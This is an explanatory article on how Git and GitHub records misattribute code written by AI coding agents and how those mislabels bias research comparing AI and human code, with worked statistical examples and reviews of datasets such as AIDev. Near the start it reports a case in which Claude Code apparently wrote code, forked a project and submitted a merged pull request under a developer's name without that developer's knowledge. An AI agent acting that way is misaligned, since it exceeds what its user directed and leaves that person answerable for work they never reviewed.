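# Misattributed Authorship and the Evidence About AI Coding Agents

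## How Git records who wrote code, and how AI work goes unrecorded

AI coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes to a software project with little human input. The best known include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Researchers want to know whether these agents speed up programmers, whether agent-written code has more bugs than human-written code, and what harm the agents cause. Much of the evidence comes from records of who wrote which code. Most of those records come from Git, the version-control system that most software projects use to keep their history, and from GitHub, the largest website for hosting Git projects.

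Git was created in 2005, long before coding agents, and it has fields for people's names. When an agent does the work, those fields often name a person who did not write the code. Less often, the record names an AI tool that had no part in the change. A study that assumes these names are correct can end up comparing "AI code" with "human code" that AI partly wrote.

### From an agent session to the main branch

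Git stores a project's history as a series of commits, each a saved change with an author field, a committer field and a free-text message. The chapter *Viewing the Commit History* in Git's online handbook defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The two differ when, for example, a contributor sends in a patch and a core member of the project applies it.

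Both names normally come from settings on the computer where someone makes the commit. Git's manual page for the commit command describes the use of personal names as only a convention. Git enforces no particular form, and the name has no effect on authentication.

An agent that runs on a developer's computer uses the same commit command and settings as the developer, so by default Git fills in the developer's name. In *The Attribution Problem*, the developer kody-w describes one such case. Claude Code wrote 338 lines of Go code for an open-source project called Gastown, made its own copy of the project, and proposed the change to the maintainers, who merged it on January 25, 2026. kody-w had written none of the code and learned of the change weeks later, when someone mentioned it. Git named kody-w as the author, and GitHub, which links commits to accounts by email address, added kody-w to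 the project's list of contributors.

Inline completion leaves even less evidence of AI use. A completion tool proposes the rest of a line or a block as a person types, and the person accepts it with a keystroke. When someone commits, Git saves the contents of files but not how the characters got there, so an accepted suggestion looks exactly like typed text.

The commit message can name contributors that the two name fields leave out. In *Commit together with co-authors*, GitHub introduced a trailer, a structured line at the end of the message, that reads "Co-authored-by" followed by a name and an email address. GitHub's example credits two human colleagues. Some agents now use the same line, and Claude Code's version begins "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The line is ordinary text, and Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that whether it appears depends on the tool's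 settings and on what the developer chooses to keep.

A contributor usually gets a change into a shared project by opening a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits. The pull request has its own title, description and submitting account. In the Gastown case, the disclosure was a line in the description that read "Generated with Claude Code". GitHub stores the description outside Git's history, so someone who downloads the project and reads its commits will not see it unless the merge copies it into a commit message.

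The last step is the merge into the project's main branch, and GitHub's *Pull request merges* lists three ways to do it. A merge commit keeps every commit from the pull request unchanged. "Rebase and merge" copies the commits one by one and always updates the committer information, so an agent named only in the committer field is no longer named in the main branch. "Squash and merge" combines all the commits into one new commit.

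Squashing does the most damage to the record. GitHub itself warns that it loses information about who authored the squashed commits. What happens to a trailer depends on the message that GitHub generates for the new commit. GitHub's *About pull request merges* gives the defaults:

- If the pull request has one commit, the new message reuses that commit's title and body, and a trailer in the body survives.
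- If it has several, the new message lists all their messages in date order, so a trailer may end up in the middle of a long text.

Maintainers can also set the default message to contain only the pull request's title, or its title and description. This leaves out the commit messages and can also remove their trailers. Whoever merges the pull request can edit the message further.

GitHub has partly fixed this problem. Until December 2019, whoever opened a pull request became the sole author of the squashed commit. Since then, according to GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019), GitHub has credited every commit author in the pull request as a co-author. This helps when an agent commits under its own name, but it helps less when the agent's commits carry the developer's name and mention the AI only in a trailer. *Include Co-authored-by lines from MR commits in squash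 commit message*, a GitLab feature request that gives Claude Code as an example, describes this gap in GitLab, which could build co-author lines from the author fields of the squashed commits but lost the lines already written in their messages.

People also rewrite what agents produce. If a developer reworks half of an agent's function before committing, Git saves only the finished version. If the rework comes after the commit, Git keeps both versions, but its line-by-line view (the "blame" command) by default shows the last commit that changed each line. So a developer who only reformats an agent's code can appear to have written the agent's logic.

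### Three labelling errors

Researchers turn these records into data by looking for a signature, meaning any explicit mark of an AI tool, such as a bot account, a trailer, a branch name or a generated-by notice. They label a change as AI if they find one and as human if they do not. This method can fail in three ways.

AI work is labeled human whenever it never carried an agent signature or lost it in the merge. Outsiders can find it impossible to tell whether this has happened. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent signature on its commits. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his or her comment. The contributor replied that AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. A dataset built on signatures would label these commits human, but which account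 is true cannot be determined from the available evidence.

Human work gets an AI label when a tool adds its mark to changes it did not make. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, began to credit Copilot as a co-author even on commits made without it. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119 after developers complained. A search rule that counts every co-author trailer as a sign of AI will also mislabel human work, because people used these trailers to credit each other before agents did.

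A commit that mixes human and AI work fits neither label. Suppose an agent writes 300 lines, and a developer then rewrites 120 of them, adds 40 more and commits the lot. The whole commit counts as AI work if it has a trailer and as human work if it doesn't. If a bug later turns up in a line the developer rewrote, a study will attribute it to the agent if there is a trailer and, correctly but by luck, to the developer if there isn't. Squashing makes these mixtures larger, since one surviving trailer can label a dozen commits as AI work when the agent wrote only one of them.

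### Who typed it, who directed it, who answers for it

Authorship is hard to attribute partly because "author" has at least three senses, which used to coincide more often than they do now. It can mean who or what wrote the code, who directed the work by setting the task, or who answers for it, having approved the change and having to deal with the consequences. In the Gastown case, Claude Code wrote the code. The developer had the agent on the machine but reports no involvement in this change, so it is hard to say that anyone directed it. Only the account holder and the maintainers who merged the change could answer for it, and the account holder did not know it existed.

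Researchers who study productivity mainly need to know who directed the work, because they compare how much a person or team finishes with and without an agent's help. Git's naming of the developer is useful to them, as long as they also know when that developer was using an agent. But *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Copilot and Devin submit work from their own bot accounts, while a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the account of the person who started the agent, whom the study calls the "launcher". A count of pull requests per human account would therefore include a developer's work through Codex but miss the same developer's work through Copilot.

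Studies of defects need a record of who wrote the code, ideally line by line, because bugs occur in particular lines. If an agent wrote those lines, the developer's name in the author field is wrong for this purpose.

Studies of incidents such as security holes and deleted data have to establish that an agent produced the faulty code or ran the harmful command. They also have to find out who approved it, because a failure of review calls for a different remedy than a failure of the tool. Git has no dedicated field for approval. The nearest substitutes are the GitHub account that merged the pull request and, in projects that require it, a "Signed-off-by" trailer, which contributors usually add to certify that they have the right to submit the code.

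### How the AIDev dataset assigns its labels

Many studies of coding agents use the same dataset of pull requests, AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests by five agents, collected up to June 22, 2025. The paper *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later version, which runs to August 1, 2025 and holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (the folders where projects keep their code and history). Most detailed analyses use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or a like. The dataset also includes reviews, comments and commits for this subset.

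AIDev finds agents by searching GitHub for their signatures, which differ by agent. The table lists the search rules that Li and colleagues published in 2025. It also gives the size of each group in the curated subset, as reported in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

| Agent | Account that opens the pull request | What the search looked for | Pull requests in the curated subset |
|---|---|---|---|
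| Codex | The developer's | Branch name beginning "codex/" | 21,799 |
| Copilot | Its own | Branch name beginning "copilot/", plus a check of the account name | 4,970 |
| Devin | Its own | Devin's bot account | 4,827 |
| Cursor | The developer's | Branch name beginning "cursor/" | 1,541 |
| Claude Code | The developer's | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 459 |

A branch is a separate line of work inside a repository, and its name is free text. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes two of AIDev's rules differently from the published search rules. Ghaleb writes that AIDev recognises Cursor by a committer identity, "cursoragent", and Codex by its integration with the platform. The two descriptions of the Codex rule may be equivalent, if the integration names the branch. For Cursor, the published rule seems more accurate, because Ghaleb finds the committer identity in 92.5% of Cursor's pull requests,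 and a rule that selected on it would have produced 100%.

The labels for Copilot and Devin are more trustworthy than Claude Code's because they rest on dedicated accounts, not on the text of the pull request. Claude Code's label rests entirely on self-declaration. Ghaleb finds its co-author line in all 458 Claude Code pull requests that remained after data cleaning, and in 0.2% of those by other agents. A Claude Code pull request without the line cannot enter the dataset under that name, so the small total in the table counts only declared work and is a poor guide to how much people used the tool.

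Undeclared AI pull requests can be counted as human in these comparisons. Li and colleagues built their human sample from pull requests opened in 2025 in the same popular repositories, leaving out those they had attributed to an agent, so the sample could include any agent pull requests their search missed. Ghaleb checked 6,618 of these pull requests for explicit AI markers, such as trailers naming a tool and links to agent sessions, and found them in 334, or 5.0%. That figure is a minimum, since the check cannot detect AI work that has no marker.

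### Why a label on a pull request does not settle the rest

AIDev labels whole pull requests, which often combine work by an agent and a developer. The curated subset links its 33,596 pull requests to 88,576 commits, about 2.6 each, and a developer can add commits to a branch that an agent started. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code in which 45.1% of merged pull requests underwent further changes during review, including bug fixes and adjustments to the project's conventions. Another study they cite found that people guided the agent more often than they edited its code directly. When people guide the agent, it may write the correction itself, but AIDev's label doesn't show whether the agent or a person did.

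Commits can also reach the main branch without a pull request, and AIDev does not include these. Horikawa and colleagues therefore labelled commits directly in 1,226 repositories, using author accounts and Claude Code's trailer. They had to leave out Codex because these rules do not identify its commits, and a commit does not record the pull request's branch name. Codex accounts for about 65% of the curated pull requests in AIDev. Claude Code accounts for 1.4% of the pull requests but 141,034 of the roughly 170,000 agent commits. Some of this difference may reflect real growth in the use of Claude Code, because the commits run from June 2025 to August 2026, a later period than the pull requests cover. But switching from pull requests to commits and changing the labelling rules is enough on its own to remove Codex, the largest agent in AIDev, from the data.

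## What wrong labels do to a comparison of AI and human code

When a study sorts commits into AI and human groups by their signatures, either group can contain both kinds of work. The error in the result depends on how many commits are in the wrong group and whether those commits differ from the rest. Statisticians studied this problem long before coding agents existed, often using surveys in which people misreported their schooling or the benefits they received. Much of what they found also applies to code.

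In an invented example, a project has 1,000 commits, 400 written by AI and 600 by people. Only 100 of the AI commits carry a signature, so a study labels 100 commits as AI and 900 as human. The true defect rate is 12% for AI commits and 8% for human commits, a gap of 4 percentage points. The example ignores chance variation, so every group has exactly the number of defects its rate implies.

### Errors that have nothing to do with defects

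Suppose the 100 declared commits are typical of all 400. Then 12 of them have defects, so the AI-labelled group has the correct defect rate of 12%. The human-labelled group contains 600 human commits, 48 with defects, and 300 undeclared AI commits, 36 with defects. Its defect rate is 84 out of 900, or 9.3%. The study therefore reports a gap of 2.7 percentage points instead of the true gap of 4.

Two shares determine how much of the gap survives. Precision is the share of AI-labelled items that really are AI work, here 100%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of human-labelled items that really are human work, here 600 out of 900, or 67%. If *a* is the true defect rate of AI work and *h* that of human work, the two groups have these rates:

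- AI-labelled: precision × *a* + (1 − precision) × *h*
- Human-labelled: (1 − NPV) × *a* + NPV × *h*

Subtracting the human-labelled rate from the AI-labelled rate gives

observed gap = (precision + NPV − 1) × (*a* − *h*)

In the example, the factor is 1 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.67, and 0.67 times 4 points is 2.7 points. The factor equals the share of AI work in the AI-labelled group minus its share in the human-labelled group. It is 1 when the labels are perfect and 0 when they are random, because random labels give both groups the same mixture of AI and human work. It is negative only if the human-labelled group has the larger share of AI work.

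The formula holds only if labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome (non-differential error). Declared AI commits must have the same defect rate as undeclared ones, and correctly labelled human commits must have the same rate as mislabelled ones. Errors then pull the measured gap towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, worked out the bias for a yes-or-no variable and showed how to remove it when the error rates are known from outside the data. Lewbel (2007), in *Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Misclassification*, showed that attenuation also arises in more flexible models.

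Textbook corrections for noisy measurements don't fit wrong authorship labels, because they usually assume that the error is unrelated to the true value, as with a scale that reads a little high or low at random. *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) points out that a yes-or-no variable cannot meet that assumption. An AI commit can only be mislabeled as human, and a human commit only as AI.

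NPV also depends on how common AI commits are, so the same labelling method distorts the comparison more as AI use grows. The table assumes that the true gap stays at 4 points, a quarter of AI commits carry a signature, and no human commits do.

| AI share of all commits | NPV | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 3.7 points |
| 40% | 67% | 2.7 points |
| 70% | 36% | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 13% | 0.5 points |

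If researchers repeated the same study every year while AI use spread, they would see the gap close. They might conclude that agents had begun writing cleaner code, even if the code had not changed.

AIDev's known error rate is low. Ghaleb's check found that 5.0% of the pull requests labelled human were mislabelled. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, checked 200 pull requests from the human side of a study based on AIDev and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI authorship despite their label (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%). If about 95% of the human labels are correct (an NPV of about 95%), mislabelling would shrink a measured gap between AI and human code by only about a twentieth. But both error estimates are minimums, and the true rate could be much higher.

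The share of pull requests that are mislabeled can be a poor guide to the share of lines that are mislabeled. Rahman and colleagues estimated that automation bots, mostly tools that update a project's dependencies, had opened 21.0% of the pull requests in the human group. But pull requests from bot accounts contributed only 676 of that group's 378,756 lines, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

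### When the declared work is the cleaner work

Suppose that in the same example the declared AI commits instead have a defect rate of 8% and the undeclared ones 13.3%. AI still causes 48 defects in 400 commits, a true rate of 12%. But the AI-labelled group now has a rate of 8%, and the human-labelled group has 88 defects in 900 commits, or 9.8%. The study would therefore report a defect rate for AI code 1.8 points lower than for human code, when the true rate is 4 points higher.

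| | Truth | Declared commits are typical | Declared commits are cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI defect rate | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Human defect rate | 8% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Gap | +4 points | +2.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Defects attributed to AI | 48 of 96 | 12 of 96 | 8 of 96 |

This is differential error, meaning error related to the outcome. It could easily arise if teams that require disclosure also review code more strictly. The bias can also go the other way. If the declared commits had a defect rate of 20% and the undeclared ones 9.3%, the AI total would again be 48 defects, but the measured gap would be 11.6 points, almost three times the true one. That could happen if beginners leave a tool's default signature in place and experienced developers remove it.

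More data doesn't help. With a million commits in the same proportions, the study would report the same wrong gap with a narrower confidence interval.

Research on social programmes faces the same problem. Nguimkeu, Denteh and Tchernis, in *On the Estimation of Treatment Effects with Endogenous Misreporting*, showed that when misreporting of participation is related to the outcome, a programme's estimated effect can have the opposite sign from its true effect. *The impact of the National School Lunch Program on child health* gives two further reasons why standard models of measurement error fail: people mostly under-report benefits, and the errors may be correlated with other characteristics of the respondents. Undeclared AI work probably has both features, since missing signatures are more common than false ones and declaration varies with the tool and the developer. Horikawa and colleagues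 describe the direction of the resulting bias as unknown for their own detectors of agent commits.

### Counts and rates

When the declared commits are typical, missing signatures lower the count of AI defects but don't change the defect rate. The labels miss 300 of the 400 AI commits and 36 of the 48 AI defects, leaving 12 defects in 100 commits. The measured rate is still 12%, but the measured count is 12 defects instead of 48.

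When declared AI commits have a lower defect rate than undeclared ones, the labels still miss 75% of the AI commits, but they miss 83% of the AI defects (40 of 48). The study therefore underestimates AI's defect rate too. The defect count is even further off, because AI causes half of all 96 defects and the study attributes only 8 to it.

A defect rate can also be wrong because its numerator and denominator come from different sources. Dividing the 12 AI defects found through signatures by the 400 AI commits known from a vendor's usage logs gives 3%, which would make AI look far safer than people. If all 48 defects traced through careful investigation are instead divided by only the 100 commits found through signatures, the rate is 48%.

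In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) measured how often AI tools review code that agents wrote. They identified 2,830,284 pull requests by agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. They treat the count as a lower bound and apply the percentage only to identifiable agent work.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb labelled a pull request as an agent's only if it had a mark in its text or came from an account that the vendor controls, because anyone can choose a branch name. This strict rule excluded 38.0% of 4,563,819 candidate pull requests, and almost all of those excluded had only a matching branch name. The exclusions lowered the count, but they would change the percentage reviewed by AI tools only if those tools reviewed the excluded pull requests more or less often than the rest. The researchers did not move the excluded pull requests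 into a human group, so any agent work among them could not distort a comparison.

### Before-and-after comparisons

Productivity studies often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in output in teams that adopted an AI tool with the change in teams that did not. The two groups can differ from the start, as long as their output would have followed the same trend without the tool (the "parallel trends" assumption). The labels become wrong when the "non-adopters" also begin to use AI.

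Suppose AI raises output by 20% for any work done with it. Among adopters, the share of work done with AI rises from 0 to 80%, which adds 16% to their output. Among the controls it rises from 0 to 40%, which adds 8%. Whatever else changed over the period affected both groups equally and drops out, so the study reports the difference, 8%. In general,

estimate = true effect × (rise in AI use among adopters − rise in AI use among controls)

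or, here, 20% × (0.80 − 0.40) = 8%. If AI use had risen by 80 points in both groups, the estimate would be zero however useful the tool was. Only the rises matter. Controls who used AI for 40% of their work both before and after would not dilute the estimate at all, provided that AI helped them equally in both periods.

An analyst who knows the real rises in AI use can reverse the dilution by dividing 8% by 0.40. In *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2015) found that this ratio depends on two conditions besides parallel trends. People who start using the treatment must gain equally in both groups, and the effect on people who already used it must not change over time.

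If the gains differ between the groups, the ratio can have the wrong sign. Suppose AI helps everyone who uses it, but new users gain 10% among adopters and 25% among controls, perhaps because the controls who turned to AI on their own had the most to gain. Adopters' output rises by 0.80 × 10% = 8% and controls' output by 0.40 × 25% = 10%. The difference is −2%, and dividing by 0.40 gives −5%.

Coding agents have improved quickly, so it is also hard to assume that their effect is constant over time. *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences* (2026) breaks the ratio down exactly into the effect on people whose use the policy changed and three unwanted terms: the effects on people who switched for other reasons, the change over time in the effect on people who used the treatment throughout, and trends unrelated to the treatment.

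de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille recommend a control group whose use of the treatment stays constant, and they show how much this can matter. They reanalysed a well-known study of the returns to education in which schooling had also risen in the control group. With a new control group where it had not, the same ratio came out twice as large. For coding agents, such a group may now be hard to find.

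The labels can also be wrong for individual developers. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, derived what the method then estimates when trends are parallel in the groups as recorded:

estimate = precision × effect on correctly recorded users − (1 − NPV) × effect on unrecorded users

The minus sign is needed because unrecorded users are in the control group, so their gains reduce the tool's measured effect. If the true effect is the same for recorded and unrecorded users, the expression reduces to (precision + NPV − 1) × true effect, with the same factor as for the defect gap.

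In simulations with a true effect of 3, Denteh and Kédagni mislabelled the units that gained the most. When every error was a user recorded as a non-user, the estimate fell to 0.7 at an overall error rate of 10% and to −0.4 at 20%. When every error was a non-user recorded as a user, the estimate stayed positive and was still 1.5 at an error rate of 50%. This is a problem for studies based on Git, whose records tend to miss AI use more often than they wrongly show it.

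Wrong labels may also violate the parallel trends assumption. Negi and Negi (2022) point out in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* that true users and true non-users can have parallel trends even when the groups as recorded do not. For example, if unrecorded AI users work on fast-growing projects, their growth raises the control group's trend even if AI didn't contribute to it.

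The same algebra applies to a randomised trial in which some people ignore their assignment. If 90% of the developers allowed to use AI use it, and 30% of those told not to use it do so anyway, a true effect of 20% appears as 20% × (0.90 − 0.30) = 12%. Dividing the 12% by 0.60 recovers the average effect on compliers, the people whose use of AI depended on the assignment. This works if the assignment affects output only through AI use and nobody would use AI only when told not to.

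Randomisation removes one of the problems, because developers who would use AI in either group are about equally common in both, so their gains cancel out even if the tools improve during the trial. But the trial then cannot measure how much those developers gain.

### Bounds on the true gap

Researchers who don't know their error rates can still work out which true gaps are consistent with the data. *Bounding mean regressions when a binary regressor is mismeasured* (Bollinger, 1996) is an early treatment of this problem. *Estimating Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous, Binary Explanatory Variables* (Frazis and Loewenstein) gives bounds that are simple to compute under fairly weak assumptions.

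If the labeling error is non-differential, an analyst can bound the true gap by choosing a maximum, λ, for the share of wrong AI labels plus the share of wrong human labels. The true gap then lies between the observed gap and the observed gap divided by (1 − λ). In the example with typical declared commits, the observed gap is 2.7 points. If no AI labels are wrong and at most a third of the human labels are, the true gap is between 2.7 and 4 points. If at most half of the human labels are wrong, the upper limit rises to 5.3.

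Without that assumption, the range becomes much wider. In the example with cleaner declared commits, an analyst might know that 300 of the 900 human-labelled commits are AI work, but not how many of the group's 88 defects are in them. Those 300 commits could contain none of the defects or all of them, so the true gap could be anything from −12.7 to +24 points. That range is too wide to show whether AI or human code has the higher defect rate.

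In this example, AI code is worse than human code if the undeclared AI commits have a defect rate above 10.1%, and better if the rate is below that. Which is true can't be determined from the study's labels, but readers can judge which is more plausible.

Rahman and colleagues ran such a sensitivity analysis in their study of how long agent code survives before someone modifies it. They treated 2.8%, 5.5% or 8.9% of the human lines as hidden agent code and assumed that people either never modified this code or modified it as often as code from supervised agents or as often as human code. A correction would remove the hidden code from the measured human rate, but their printed formula mixes it in. The adjustment is therefore nearly the right size but in the wrong direction. In the example with typical declared commits, mixing in the hidden code would raise the human defect rate from 9.3% to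 10.2%, while removing it gives the true rate of 8%.

They also narrowed the question, describing their comparison as one between explicitly agent-attributed contributions and the standard developer workflow, which may include undeclared AI. Signatures can support that comparison, but it doesn't show how AI code differs from code people wrote without AI.

Denteh and Kédagni derive bounds from two or more sources of labels with different error rates, which the analyst does not have to specify. For coding agents, the sources might be signatures and a survey of developers. The method assumes that the choice of source affects only the labelling errors, not the outcomes or who really used AI. Lewbel instead uses an instrument, a variable that is related to real AI use but not to the size of its effect. The date a company bought licences might qualify, if it bought them for reasons unrelated to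 how much its developers would gain.

### Checking a sample

The most direct remedy is to find out who really wrote a random sample of the commits. In the running example, checking 90 human-labelled commits would show that AI wrote about 30 of them. A sample of that size is enough to estimate NPV to within about 10 points and to correct for non-differential error.

A sample of 30 undeclared AI commits is too small to show whether the error is differential, because only about four of them would have defects. To estimate the defect rate of undeclared AI commits to within 4 percentage points, researchers would need about 280 of them, and they would have to check more than 800 of the 900 human-labelled commits to find that many.

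Sampling by outcome requires far fewer checks. Suppose researchers check all 88 human-labelled commits with defects and a random 100 of the 812 without. In the example with cleaner declared commits, they would find that AI wrote 45% of the commits with defects and about 32% of those without, so the labelling error is clearly larger among commits with defects. From these 188 checks, they would estimate a true gap of about 4 points, with a sampling range of roughly 1 to 8 points. This estimate corrects the sign of the gap, which the uncorrected study got wrong.

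All of this assumes that the checkers can tell whether AI was used. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of changes to the instruction files that developers write for agents, audited 150 pull requests and found that its labels had missed AI involvement in three, or 2.0%. With so few errors, the real rate could plausibly be between just under 1% and nearly 6%. An auditor who reads the same pull requests can also miss unreported AI use, so a low error rate is weak evidence that the human label is accurate. Tool logs or interviews with the developers would be better evidence.

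The same approach works for errors in the outcome. Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify why people had changed a piece of code and compared the results with 618 labels assigned by hand. After they corrected for the models' error rates, the estimated share of changes that fixed defects was between 23.1% and 26.1% in all three groups, and the groups' ranges overlapped.

### Learning from the declared cases

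Another option is to estimate the undeclared AI work from the declared cases. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied data in which some cases are known positives and the rest are a mixture of positives and negatives. They wanted to find proteins missing from a database of those involved in signalling across cell membranes. A protein could have this role without being in the database, just as AI may have written code that has no signature.

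For commits, their method would work as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict whether a commit carries a signature. Call the predicted probability *g*.
2. Estimate *c*, the share of AI commits that carry a signature, as the average of *g* over declared commits that the classifier did not see in training.
3. Divide *g* by *c* to get the probability that AI wrote a commit with those features.

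In the running example *c* is 0.25, so a commit with *g* = 0.2 has an 80% chance of being AI-written, based on its features alone. If the commit has no signature, the probability falls to 75%, and an analyst can count it as three quarters of an AI commit and one quarter of a human one. Since 10% of all commits and 25% of AI commits are declared, AI commits must make up 40% of the total.

If the declared AI commits are typical of all AI commits, subtraction gives the human defect rate. At the declared rate of 12%, the 300 undeclared AI commits account for 36 of the 84 defects in the human-labelled group. The remaining 48 defects belong to the 600 human commits, which gives the correct rate of 8%.

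Elkan and Noto tested the estimate of *c* on artificial data in which they labelled 20% of the positives, and obtained 19.3%. On the protein records, their classifiers did better than the best earlier method.

The method assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of all positives. If they are not, the correction can increase the error. In the example with cleaner declared commits, the analyst would assign the undeclared AI commits a defect rate of 8%, or 24 defects, and leave 64 for the 600 human commits. The corrected gap would be −2.7 points, further from the true +4 than the uncorrected −1.8.

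The estimate of *c* also assumes that AI and human commits are separable, meaning that the features of a declared commit identify its author with certainty. If those features give only an 80% probability of AI authorship on average, step 2 gives 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the estimated AI share rises from 40% to 50%. Bekker and Davis (2018) describe both assumptions as very strong in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*.

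According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), most data of this type has selection bias, for instance because the labelled cases are the more obvious ones. Bekker and Davis propose a weaker condition than fully random labelling, in which labelling need only be random among cases with the same relevant attributes. Applied to commits, this would allow Claude Code users to declare more often than Cursor users, as long as declaration was random among each tool's users. The analyst then needs a separate *c* for each tool, but Git does not record which tool produced an unsigned commit.

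## Who declares AI use, who does not, and what the tools record by default

Declared AI commits can represent undeclared ones only if the two are otherwise alike. That would be roughly true if signatures went missing by chance, as when a squash merge drops a trailer. But a signature may also be missing because the tool never wrote one, the developer switched it off, or the project's rules made it unwise to admit using AI. Any of these reasons could be correlated with code quality.

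### What developers write about AI

In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) studied how developers credit AI tools and how other people react. Kraishan searched GitHub for commit messages containing the name of an AI tool or a phrase such as "AI-generated", and kept 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories, dated January 2023 to December 2025. Kraishan then used 77 text patterns to sort the commits into four types.

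| Type | Example | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit credit | "generated by Copilot" | 4,215 | 29.5% |
| Implicit credit | "ChatGPT helped" | 142 | 1.0% |
| Mention only | "Adding Copilot support" | 9,260 | 64.8% |
| No AI term | | 683 | 4.8% |

The patterns matched a human reader's judgment on 91 of 100 test commits. Kraishan concludes that AI use is widespread, at 95.2% of commits, and that developers openly disclose it in fewer than a third of cases.

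The design can't support either conclusion. The 95.2% results from the search, which looked for commits that mention AI. A commit that adds Copilot support to a product mentions Copilot, but a person may have written every line of it. The search also missed AI-written commits whose messages don't mention AI. So 29.5% is roughly the share of AI mentions that credit the tool, and the share of AI work that carries a credit could be much lower or higher.

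The share of commits that explicitly credit the AI tool they mention varies widely by tool. It is 80.5% for Claude, 12.2% for ChatGPT, 9.0% for Copilot, 8.6% for Cursor and 1.3% for the completion tool Tabnine. Claude accounts for about a quarter of the commits that mention AI but about 71% of the explicit credits. Claude Code writes the credit itself, which is a simpler explanation than Kraishan's suggestion that each tool has its own culture and that Claude's reflects Anthropic's emphasis on transparency.

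Explicit credit was close to zero in early 2024 and still only 6.0% in July 2025. It jumped to 58.9% in September, then settled at around 40%. Over the same period, Claude's rate showed no trend and Copilot's rose only to 7.4%, so the jump probably came more from a growing number of Claude commits than from developers becoming more open about using AI. Kraishan also names increased use of Claude as a likely cause.

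GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per keyword, so the sample behind these figures doesn't show how much developers use each tool. The paper describes filters that should have left only repositories with at least 100 stars, created before 2023. But 92.8% of the commits come from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, and 12,283 come from repositories created in 2023 or later, so the results mostly describe small, new projects.

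Kraishan then looked at reactions to the 3,239 commits that belonged to a pull request. Commits that explicitly credited an AI tool drew 3.68 comments on average, compared with 3.05 for those that only mentioned one. Questions appeared in 38% of the comments on the first group and 31% of those on the second. The number of reviews didn't differ significantly, and the tone was close to neutral in both groups. Kraishan infers that developers face little social penalty for disclosing AI use.

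The comparison group includes human work on AI features, so the comparison does not show how people react to the same AI-written code with and without a credit, which is what a developer deciding whether to disclose needs to know. Developers who expected a hostile reception may also have left the credit out, in which case the sample of explicit credits comes mainly from friendlier projects.

In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) checked keyword matches by hand to identify false ones. They started with 258,216 repositories and filtered out those that looked abandoned, undocumented or too small, which left 14,785 in February 2024. They then searched commit messages, code comments and documentation for "ChatGPT" and "Copilot". Of 3,004 matches, 1,292 were what the researchers call self-admitted use, which included passages of documentation that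 regulate AI use. More than half of the matches were something else, so a count based on keywords alone can overstate self-admitted use.

The 1,292 admissions came from 156 of the 14,785 repositories searched, or about 1.1%. The paper's summary instead compares the 156 with "more than 250,000" repositories. A single project, the web interface of the cryptocurrency exchange PancakeSwap, accounted for 1,008 of the admissions. Its developers had let Copilot write their pull request descriptions and then reused the text in commit messages. A search for "Generated by Copilot" would label all of those commits as AI code, although the notice shows only that AI wrote the description.

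The other 284 admissions are more varied. The most common tasks were generating code (105 instances) and translation (50). In 13 cases, a developer mentioned AI while changing code that AI had generated earlier, and nine of these changes were bug fixes. One developer disabled some code and left a note warning others not to trust Copilot because it might have confused the axes of a 3D space. If that code had worked, the developer would have had no reason to mention Copilot. Admissions of this kind over-represent AI code that failed, though the nine bug fixes are a small share of the 284.

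Xiao and colleagues also used the admissions to estimate when 151 projects began using AI. They found no general rise in code churn, the share of new lines that developers revert or rewrite within two weeks. If developers had been using AI for months before anyone mentioned it, the "before" period already included AI-assisted work, and the measured change is too small. The sample also predates the wide use of coding agents, so it mostly covers chat and completion tools.

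### How defaults shape the data

Whether a commit names the AI tool that helped write it often depends on a setting the developer may never have looked at. Claude Code adds its co-author trailer unless the user turns it off, and Cursor's trailer is also optional.

Whether a commit names Copilot by default depends on where Copilot runs. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), when Copilot works as an agent on GitHub's servers, it is the author of every commit and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. Since March 2026, each of these commits has also linked to a session log, where a reviewer or researcher can see what the agent did. In March 2026, commits made in the VS Code editor did not name Copilot unless the user had asked for it.

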